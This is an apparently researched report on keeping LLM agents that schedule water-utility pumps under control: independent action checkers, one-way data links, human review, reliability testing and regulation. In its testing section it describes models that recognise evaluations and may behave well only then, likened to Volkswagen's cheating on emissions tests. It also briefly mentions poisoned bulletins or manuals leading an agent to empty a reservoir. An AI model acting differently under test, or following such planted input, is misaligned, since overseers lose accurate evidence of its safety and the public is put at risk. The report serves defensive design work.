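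The best-known success of this kind of system involved a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio three times. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed information only about the aircraft and the terrain, not about what had gone wrong with the pilot.

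*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes two later versions of the idea. Neural Simplex pairs a neural network with a verified controller, and Distributed Simplex gives each agent its own local checker. Distributed Simplex might help with the 100 utilities that all start their pumps when electricity gets cheap. Each utility's plan passes its own overflow check, so somebody has to add a local rule that keeps the total safe, such as letting each utility start no more than half a megawatt of pumps every 15 minutes. The jump of 200 megawatts then becomes four steps of 50.

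Black-Box Simplex covers controllers whose internals nobody can inspect, which describes a rented model fairly well. It appears in *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for LLMs that advise industrial plants. The model records its proposed action, and an independent program decides whether the action is eligible and, if not, reports the first check it failed. *ADMITBench* is an evaluation tool and lacks Simplex's guarantees, but version A could divide the work the same way, so that the operator sees only schedules that have passed and can find out why the others failed.

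*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates a controller's capability from its authority. Under this principle, the agent can run the pumps for no longer than the calculated limit, however capable it is.

### When the level reading is wrong

The checker's calculations all depend on the level reading. Suppose the sensor in reservoir 2 reads 4.0 metres when the true level is 5.0. The checker again calculates a worst case of 4.9 metres and approves four hours of pumping. But the reservoir is already at its limit, and four hours of pumping could raise the level to 5.8 metres. If the walls are 5.5 metres high, the reservoir starts to overflow after two and a half hours.

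A second sensor fixes this if it is independent. Suppose a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, with its own cable and its own input to the checker, shows 5.0 metres. If both sensors were accurate to within 0.1 metres, their readings would differ by at most 0.2, so one of them must be faulty. The checker should then use the higher reading to check the overflow limit and the lower one to check the minimum, and call an operator. Starting from 5.0 metres, it blocks all pumping.

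If both sensors' readings go through one PLC that applies the wrong scale, both show 4.0 and the checker approves the plan. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that simply duplicating sensors leaves a system vulnerable to such shared faults, while using different kinds of sensor reduces them. For example, a float and a pressure gauge make a better pair than two floats.

Three days after the Buncefield explosion, the mountaintop reservoir at the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri overflowed and its embankment gave way. The flood carried off the home of a park superintendent's family, all of whom survived. The station pumped water into the reservoir at night to generate electricity by day. Its pressure sensors had come loose from their mountings and read too low, so the automation kept pumping. Backup probes, independent of those sensors, were meant to stop the pumps, but they were mounted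 higher than the lowest part of the wall, and nobody had checked their position against the wall's actual height.

The checker's model of the plant can be wrong in the same way. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model. If the utility adds a third pump of the same size, the level in reservoir 2 can rise by 0.3 metres an hour, so a true level of 4.0 metres could reach 5.2 metres after four hours. A checker that still uses the old rate would calculate 4.9 metres. Whoever installs the pump has to update the rate, but could easily not be told to.

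### Data out, no path in

An agent in the office network can work with plant data without being able to reach the plant. CISA and its partners recommend "push-based" designs, in which a computer inside the operational technology (OT) network sends readings out and no outside system keeps a connection into that network. The strictest form is a data diode, a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the office's end. The link cannot carry data back to the plant, whatever software runs on either side.

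If a hardware link only lets data flow from the plant to the agent, a stolen agent login cannot be used to operate pumps, and malware in one of the agent's libraries can corrupt a report but cannot change a setpoint. The agent still receives levels, flows and motor temperatures, a few seconds late. A firewall is more flexible but weaker, because it runs software that has flaws.

Surveys suggest that many plants are far from this. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that OT devices often share network segments with other company equipment. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey of 330 professionals, found that half of the reported incidents involved unauthorised access from outside, and that 31% of respondents had no formal central inventory of the remote access points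 into their OT. A utility that doesn't know all of its remote access points can't guarantee that its agent won't find an open one.

John Strand, who owns a security company, says in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) that operators can't isolate some old systems from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. A plant with such systems has good reason to put its agent on a separate network first, because that is easier than moving the old systems.

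Separation does not stop an operator from entering a bad schedule by hand. It also rules out version B in its plain form. To keep version B, the utility has to allow a narrow connection, such as a gateway that accepts two target levels and an expiry time, checks that they are numbers in range, and passes them to the action checker. The gateway would hold no general login and run nothing the agent sends. This would expose much less than a remote desktop session, but an attacker who controls the agent can still use it to send any pair of permitted numbers.

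### Do people notice a bad proposal?

An operator can catch mistakes that no rule covers, such as a plan to fill reservoir 2 on the day a contractor is working inside it. But operators may not always catch them, because people tend to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and to overlook problems the computer doesn't flag. Psychologists call this automation bias.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested how well people catch a computer aid's errors by having students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an aid that reported problems. It was right most of the time but missed a few events that the gauges clearly showed. Students without the aid responded to 97% of those events, and students with it responded to 59%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took that action about 65% of the time, even though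 the gauges contradicted the recommendation.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

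Language models have the same effect on people trained to use them. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The loss is much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, perhaps partly because the advice on the other three cases was correct.

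Gaole He and colleagues (2025) had 248 people work with an LLM agent on everyday tasks, some of them risky, such as payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, with varying amounts of human involvement. Participants too readily trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong. Operators could make the same mistake with a pump schedule that looks plausible but contains one wrong number.

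None of these participants ran a waterworks, and an operator who has watched the same two reservoirs for ten years may do better. But the effect appears in pilots' tasks, X-ray reading and diagnosis, so it probably occurs in control rooms too.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, which would take the approval rate for bad requests. But people who approve requests this often are forming a habit, and Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for letting a classifier handle many of the decisions instead.

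An Anthropic analysis from February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. This may well be the better method for code that sits in a file until someone runs it, but when an agent controls a pump, intervention comes too late if the harm takes seconds. CISA and its partners warn that problems with an AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators are aware of them.

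An agent's errors are harder for a reviewer to catch when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to find tools in images resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. If the water agent proposes one bad schedule in 1,000, an operator who reviews one schedule a day will see a bad one about every three years.

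Airports keep screeners alert by projecting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. The utility could likewise occasionally give its operators a deliberately bad schedule that the SCADA system would refuse to load. This keeps operators alert and lets the utility measure how many bad schedules they catch.

It also helps if the operator forms an opinion before seeing the agent's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied too heavily on an AI less often when they had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice, or wait for the advice, than when the advice came with an explanation. People liked the designs that made them commit or wait least. An operator could estimate the evening's lowest level from the raw readings before the agent's schedule appears. The readings have to come straight from the plant rather than through the agent, or a library error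 that adds 2 metres to the level will distort both the operator's estimate and the agent's schedule.

### Alarm floods and time pressure

The utility's only protection against a slowly emptying reservoir is an alarm on the operator's screen, which the operator can miss among other alarms. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds, and only a few of them mattered. Under a widely used British industry guideline, about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable over the long run.

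Every AI tool added to the control room counts toward the operator's alarm limit. The grid monitor that Hoque and colleagues tested raises six false alarms a shift, which would take up an eighth of that limit. If the agent also asks for approval every ten minutes, its requests alone reach the limit before any equipment fails. CISA and its partners list this among the risks of AI in OT, because false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

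The agent should therefore send the operator few approval requests, and send them early. If it submits one schedule at six in the evening for pumping that starts at ten, the operator has four hours to think, phone a colleague or walk to the reservoir. An operator who has 30 seconds to approve a valve closure has little choice but to trust the agent. The checker and the pressure switch should make decisions that fast, and where neither can, no AI should make them.

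### Stopping the agent and running by hand

The last barrier is a return to the older automation or, if that fails too, to manual operation. CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems and to write down how to bypass or replace the AI.

Switching the agent off leaves its last setpoint in place. If the agent set reservoir 1 to 2 metres because of a poisoned manual, the PLC will keep it there after the server loses power. The stop procedure has to restore the old fixed start and stop levels, and the PLC should hold its own copy of them. Having every setpoint from the agent expire, say after 12 hours, is safer still, because the old levels then return even if nobody notices that the agent has stopped.

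The fallback also has to start from whatever state the agent leaves. For example, an agent that delays pumping until electricity is cheap may leave a reservoir with two hours of water in it, and the operator on duty may need one of those hours to find out what is wrong. The checker can prevent this by enforcing a lower limit on the water level that allows for the time people need to respond.

If the attack or fault has also disabled SCADA, the utility has to send people to the pumps. In December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine through the grid companies' control systems. Crews drove to the substations, switched the breakers by hand and restored supply within hours. They could do so because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

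Many plants can't count on running manually for long. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, cites a finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd. The paper urges US policymakers to make resilience a central aim of AI security policy.

The figure comes from a survey that the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, had published a week earlier. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central SCADA or DCS control. Fifteen percent considered themselves fully capable, 34% answered "partially" and 40% did not know. The survey therefore doesn't show that the other 85% would fail. The 40% are the more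 worrying group, because a site that had ever tried running manually would know whether it could.

Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, adds that the survey was sponsored by seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring for industrial networks. The answers are also self-assessments, and they concern the loss of central control. That is worse than the loss of an agent, because a utility that stops its agent still has its PLCs and screens, whereas the 15% figure applies when those are lost too.

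Executives were more confident in a separate, smaller SANS survey. Every security leader who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised, with 62% expecting it to run temporarily on manual controls. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. But only 58% of the leaders' exercises require attendance by the plant managers and frontline staff who would have to operate the plant manually.

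People lose skill when a machine does the work for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people the hard parts, with less practice than before. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found a similar effect at four Polish clinics where experienced doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Within months, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers compared periods before and after the AI arrived, so other changes may have contributed.

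Water operators who approve a finished schedule every evening will probably lose their feel for how fast the reservoirs fall. In many plants, only a few people have that knowledge already. In the SANS survey, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. The utility could switch the agent off for one week in every two months so that operators practice planning the pumping themselves. This would also let the utility test its fallback at a time it chooses, though electricity would cost somewhat more in those weeks.

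The same applies to systems that other companies run. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) recommends quick recovery or manual fallbacks for critical third-party systems, citing the 2025 attack on Collins Aerospace, which crippled the company's software and caused weeks of flight delays and cancellations. Waterfall sells network protection, but its advice also applies to a rented AI model, which can become unavailable without any attack on the utility.

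### What a constrained agent can still do

If a person has to approve everything and a checker refuses anything unusual, a utility might have little reason to use an agent, because the older automation seems cheaper.

In the pump schedule example, the utility would keep about six-sevenths of the saving from night pumping even if the checker required a safety reserve. Between eight in the morning and ten in the evening, the town draws 3,500 cubic metres from reservoir 1, and the level falls from 5 to 1.5 metres. Replacing that water takes seven hours of pumping, all at the cheap night price. If the checker requires four hours of normal demand above the 1-metre minimum, so that people have time to take over, the level may not fall below 2 metres, and the agent has to pump 500 cubic metres during the day. That takes one hour, and the other six hours of pumping still run at night.

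Other schedules would lose more. If the reservoir were half the size, the same reserve would take up most of the capacity available to the agent. This calculation is worth doing before installing the agent, because it may show little left to optimise.

An agent can do a lot of useful work without being able to send anything into the plant. CISA and its partners describe a maintenance system that only reads OT data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. An agent with a one-way feed could do this for the pumps, read the bulletins and past tickets, and draft the work order. The agents at California's grid operator save analysts time but cannot switch lines. Thapa and colleagues call the general pattern "bounded deployment". It uses narrow permissions, isolation, human approval and rollback to limit an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can cause.

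A good checker can give engineers more freedom to change the agent. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, because the checker's guarantee doesn't depend on that controller. The utility could then install a new model or an urgent security fix in version B without retesting the whole pumping system, which removes some of the delay of direct control. They add that a checker should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in the main controller. An agent that the checker overrules every night is useless, and each refusal relies on the checker being right.

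The checker's main drawback is that it can block the best response to an emergency. When a water main bursts, that response may be to drain one reservoir on purpose to keep the hospital supplied, even though no engineer wrote this into the rules. The checker will block the command, and an agent that could have acted in ten seconds has to wait for a person. The agent can still show the operator which valve to close and what the reservoir level will be an hour later, and the operator can override the limit with a key that the agent doesn't have.

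## What testing can show about an agent's reliability

Suppose version B of the water agent writes one schedule a day for a year, and all 365 turn out fine. An agent that averages three bad schedules a year would still have a 5% chance of producing none in that time, so the utility can only just rule out a rate that high. Whether three a year is tolerable and how much testing the utility needs both depend on what a bad schedule can do and which barriers would stop it.

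### Counting failure-free trials

If an agent fails each trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the utility needs enough trials that an agent with that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At one schedule a day, the two tests would take about 8 and 82 years.

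A single failure raises the number of schedules the utility needs from 3,000 to about 4,700. In practice, engineers would fix the cause, which changes the agent and restarts the count. The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they recognise only 80% of bad schedules, the utility needs 3,750 schedules without a detected failure instead of 3,000. Some failures, such as a pump that wears out early, may take months to show.

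### Safety integrity levels

The safety standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level applies to one safety function, such as stopping the pumps at 100 psi, rather than to a whole product. The usual measure is the probability that the function fails when it is needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Failure-free trials to show the upper limit |
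|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 29,956 |

In an example from IEC (2022), a fatal accident would happen about once in 10 years without protection. A SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers that to about once in 800 years.

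These bands are for functions that have to act less than once a year on average. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). SIL 1, the lowest level, allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. This scale fits version B better, because the agent sets the pumps every day. One dangerous schedule in 1,000 days is one in 24,000 hours, about four times the SIL 1 limit. Showing the SIL 1 rate through operation alone would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years.

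Manufacturers don't earn these levels through testing alone. Engineers can measure how fast parts wear out, but they generally can't calculate the probability of a systematic failure, such as a wrong specification or a software error. The standard therefore also requires certain methods of specifying, designing and reviewing the system. Lundteigen points out that these methods work badly for AI because the specification is only implicit in the training data, reviewers can't check the model as they would ordinary code, and the model's behaviour is hard to predict.

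### What the standards allow

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Lundteigen writes that it "does not permit" AI. Analog Devices interprets it less strictly in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, saying that it recommends against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Under either interpretation, certifying an LLM for a safety function would be very difficult.

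*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives more detailed guidance. It divides AI technology into three classes. Class I can satisfy existing safety standards, and class II can do so with additional methods. For class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. ISO/IEC expect deep learning models to fall mostly into class II or III, and a general-purpose LLM seems to belong in class III.

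The report also sorts AI by its use. Levels A and B cover AI that is part of a safety function or is used to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, the AI is separated from the function so that it cannot affect it. Class III technology has a known route to acceptable safety only at level D. Version B is probably at level C, because a bad schedule could make the pressure switch act more often. A hard limit in the PLC that keeps pressure well below 100 psi might move it to level D.

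In February 2025, the IEC circulated a draft third edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. It would apply to class I software, and to class II software together with a new specification, TS 22440. Class III software would remain outside its scope. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the final edition in early 2027.

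TS 22440 will turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. Comments on its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the first part as a project.

Engineers had similar doubts about PLCs in the 1980s. According to Lundteigen, they worried that software was less transparent than relays, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. Industry developed methods to deal with these problems, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. The same could happen with AI, but engineers can read a PLC's program line by line, which they can't do with an AI model.

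### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined claims such as one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years), a common requirement for critical aircraft controls. They argued that testing could never support such a claim, and that a good development process, separately written versions of the software, or mathematical proof could not supply the missing evidence.

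By their rule of thumb, a system that has run for some time without failing has roughly an even chance of running that long again. For trials, if every failure rate is equally likely before testing starts, the probability of n more passes after n passes is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), which is about one half. The water agent ran for a year without failing, so it has about a 50% chance of doing so for another year.

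Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

One reply is to combine tests with other evidence, as Xingyu Zhao and colleagues (2020) did for self-driving cars. Suppose engineers have good reasons to be 90% sure that the agent fails once in 10,000 schedules, and think that otherwise it fails once in 100. After 300 clean schedules, the probability of the worse rate falls from 10% to 0.6%. But if the worse rate is one in 1,000, the probability falls only to 8%, because such an agent has a 74% chance of passing all 300 trials. The result also depends on the initial 90%, and it's hard to see what would justify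 that number for an LLM.

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini (2022) suggest that a company first seek confidence that a system won't cause an accident during an early, limited phase of use, rather than try to prove that it will be safe for its whole life. If that phase goes well, it supports a longer one. This suits a utility that can let its agent run one reservoir for a month, but the utility still needs some confidence in the agent at the start.

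### When the trials don't count

The formula assumes independent trials, drawn from real operating conditions, on an unchanged system. Even without an attacker, the first two assumptions can fail. An agent faces nearly the same problem on each day of a ten-day heatwave. If all 3,000 days came in groups like this, they would contain only about 300 independent trials, enough to show a failure rate below 1% but not below 0.1%. A hundred utilities using the same agent could collect 3,000 days of data in a month, but all of it would come from the same season.

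Tests can also be run under conditions that differ from those where the agent will be used. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on the records of one US hospital system. The program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and was much less accurate than its developer had reported. Similarly, an agent tested at a large utility with spare pumps might do much worse at a small one without them.

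An agent's average performance on random inputs does not predict how it will handle an input chosen by an attacker. If one bulletin in a million can make the agent empty a reservoir, a test of 30,000 randomly chosen bulletins will probably miss it, but an attacker needs to find and send only that one. This is why the stronger Shade attacker did so much better against the same Claude Opus 5 model.

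An update can make earlier test results unreliable, even if it improves the agent. If the utility changes the model, the prompt or a library every week, each version writes only seven schedules. If all seven are free of failures, the utility can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 35%. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) tested whether two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, could identify prime numbers, and found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the drop may be due more to a change in how it answered than to a loss of ability. Even so, users could no longer rely on tests of the first version.

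Safety engineers have long known that changes are risky. In a British study of 34 incidents, cited by IEC, changes made after the control system went into service were the primary cause of 20% of the failures. Lundteigen notes that even a new setpoint in a safety system may require engineers to revise the original hazard analysis. Even a utility that keeps an open-weight model unchanged for years can't reasonably refuse security fixes to the software around it. Rerunning its saved test cases after each fix would catch many new faults, but the operating record from before the fix would still be weaker evidence of reliability than it was.

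A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but other systems have been designed to do so. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect official tests and reduce emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will only increase false confidence in it.

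### Current evidence

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess instead of answering "I don't know". In autumn 2026 tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, they guessed on between 4% and 59% of the questions they couldn't answer correctly.

These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to. A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer to about 18% of all questions. The test also measures factual recall, while the water agent can look up a pump's limits in a manual. The rates matter more when the manual is missing or doesn't give the limit. An operator would then want the agent to say that it doesn't know, because running the pump at an invented limit could damage it.

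Agents also have to succeed repeatedly. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time will complete it eight times in a row only 43% of the time, if the attempts are independent. In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues measured this with *τ-bench*, a test of how agents handle customer requests. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try, and it succeeded on all eight tries for fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 newer models and found that reliability had improved much less than ability. The study predates the strongest current models.

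There is little evidence on how reliably agents do plant work. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel and colleagues, 2025) contains about 140 tasks in industrial maintenance, such as finding the cause of an abnormal reading and preparing a work order. The best model completed roughly two-thirds of them. Today's models would presumably do better, but even a perfect score on 140 independent tasks would show only that the failure rate is below about 2%. At that rate, an agent that sets a pump schedule every day could still get it wrong seven days a year. *WaterAdmin*, the simulated water network, measures electricity use and pressure, not how often an agent makes a dangerous mistake.

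### Simulators, test benches and trials without authority

Thapa and colleagues point out that much AI security research assumes offline tests in a controlled environment, while infrastructure operators must keep a service running and have limited time for testing. CISA and its partners therefore recommend testing first on dedicated equipment, then on more realistic copies of the plant, and finally in production.

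Engineers can run large numbers of tests in a simulator. If the agent takes two minutes to schedule one day, 50 copies can work through 30,000 simulated days in 20 hours. Engineers can also include broken sensors and burst mains, which they could not safely try on a real town.

Simulation can reduce the number of trials needed by concentrating on dangerous days. Suppose that only one day in 100 is difficult enough for the agent to fail, perhaps because it is hot and a pump is out of service. To show that the overall failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers then need to show that the rate on those days is below one in 10, which takes 29 trials without a failure instead of 3,000. Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023) used a more advanced version of this idea to speed up simulated tests of self-driving cars by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The reduction depends on knowing which days are dangerous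 and how common they are. If the agent also fails on ordinary days for a reason nobody anticipated, the 29 trials won't reveal it.

The simulator can also contain its builders' mistaken assumptions. If they assume that level sensors stay attached to the wall, no simulated schedule will cause the kind of failure that occurred at the Taum Sauk reservoir, where the sensors came loose.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the agent to a real PLC and real SCADA software, while a computer simulates the water. This can reveal mistakes that a pure simulation misses. For example, the agent might send a target of 4.5 metres to a controller that expects centimetres, or send a command twice because the first reply got lost. A real controller runs in real time, so a 24-hour schedule takes 24 hours to test. CISA and its partners note that virtual controllers are faster when engineers don't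 need to model physical effects.

The next step is to run the agent on live data without giving it control of the pumps. It receives the same readings, forecasts and bulletins as in service, but its schedule goes into a log hidden from the operators, who plan the pumping as usual. Afterwards, an engineer compares the two schedules without knowing which is which. After 299 days without a bad schedule, the utility can claim a failure rate below 1%, provided the days were varied enough. The agent also has few clues that it is in a trial, because its inputs are those of a normal working day.

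This trial can miss errors that build up over time, because the agent's schedules are never carried out. Suppose each schedule would leave the reservoir 20 centimetres lower than the day before. In service, the level would fall by 2 metres in ten days. But in the trial, the agent starts every morning from the level the operators left, so each schedule may look acceptable. To find this error, engineers have to run a series of the agent's schedules through a simulator, or give the agent control of one reservoir under close supervision.

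### Checked advice and direct control

If the utility wants fewer than one harmful schedule in 10,000 and nothing checks the agent, it needs about 30,000 failure-free trials. If an operator independently checks each schedule and catches at least nine in ten of the bad ones, the agent can produce up to one bad schedule in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 failure-free trials to show. The utility also has to test the operators. If they catch 29 deliberately bad schedules in a row, that supports a catch rate of at least nine in ten. Each of the two claims has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are true is at least 90%.

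Operator review reduces the proof an agent needs only if the operators catch the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. If the planted schedules contain obvious errors and the agent's errors are subtle, the 29 successes are weak evidence that operators will catch the agent's errors. If the operators read only the agent's summary, they may catch almost nothing, and the agent needs nearly as much proof as it would for direct control. Safety rules can still apply to an agent described as advisory, because IEC's examples of safety-related systems include decision-support tools whose errors affect safety.

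Human checks can also introduce errors. ISO/IEC describe a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too cautious, unaware that there is ice on the road. Similarly, an operator could reject a schedule because it fills the reservoir early, unaware that there is a good reason to do so. The trial therefore has to count good schedules that operators changed for the worse, as well as bad ones they let through.

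An automatic checker is easier to test than a person or an LLM. Engineers can run 30,000 proposed schedules through it in minutes, read all of its code and leave it unchanged for years, even if the agent changes every week. Version B can therefore also need less proof, but only for the harms the checker covers. An agent that constantly tops up reservoir 2 breaks no limit on level or pressure, but some of the water may stay there so long that it loses its chlorine. If the checker has no rule for this, the utility can rely only on the agent's own record.

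## When agents should be excluded and when constrained

The water utility's manager wants a list of the jobs the agent may do. Cybersecurity agencies have published differing advice on this, and the binding rules for waterworks and power grids rarely mention AI agents.

### Official advice

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners all but rule out LLMs for safety decisions in OT but are less strict about other decisions. They ask operators to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, which discourages version B of the water agent but does not forbid it. They also want operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job, which for the water utility might be a timer that starts the pumps when electricity gets cheap.

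In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners, again including CISA, advised keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If taken literally, this advice would rule out even version A. But the agencies wrote it for office IT and refer readers to the December guidance for OT. They also seem to mean the limit as a starting point, because they recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases. Both documents are voluntary.

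On 24 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the ACSC's parent agency, called agents a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders. It did not tell organisations to stop using agents, but advised starting with lower-risk uses, expanding autonomy only as assurance improves, and keeping human approval for high-impact actions.

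### Binding rules in Europe

The EU AI Act does not ban agents from infrastructure, but it places duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market in December 2027 has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it later, except that systems for public authorities, which may well include a city waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030.

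The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or automation do not qualify. The water agent is meant to save electricity, so its provider might consider it exempt. But Orrick notes that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* adds that three of the new provisions apply only from August 2028, eight months after the infrastructure duties begin.

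The European Commission has drafted guidelines on where the line falls. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists three conditions that a system must meet to be high-risk: it is a safety component, it serves one of the listed sectors, and its operator is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk in a large city and not in the small town next door. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples, including these:

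| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a water network | Forecasting electricity demand |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Predicting maintenance needs of gas pipelines |
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic without triggering any changes |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Detecting anomalies for a grid operator to check |

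The two examples in the last row are hard to tell apart. Version B resembles the system that adjusts traffic lights, because it changes what equipment does, while version A is closer to the analysis that only informs people. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the draft, human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions. The Commission is also monitoring proposals to extend the category to systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure. That extension would probably cover a pump scheduler.

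### Binding rules and drafts in the United States

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the CIP standards, the mandatory cyber security rules for the high-voltage grid. Tom Alrich, who comments on these standards, writes in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that they neither allow nor forbid AI. They cover systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes. In Alrich's reading, they don't apply to an LLM that advises an authorised operator, even if the operator follows the advice. This reading is convenient for utilities, but an operator under time pressure can turn bad advice into a switching action in less than a minute.

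In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a new version of one of the standards, CIP-003-11. It requires authentication of remote users and detection of malicious communications for systems that the standards class as low-impact. These general security measures would also help against a stolen agent login.

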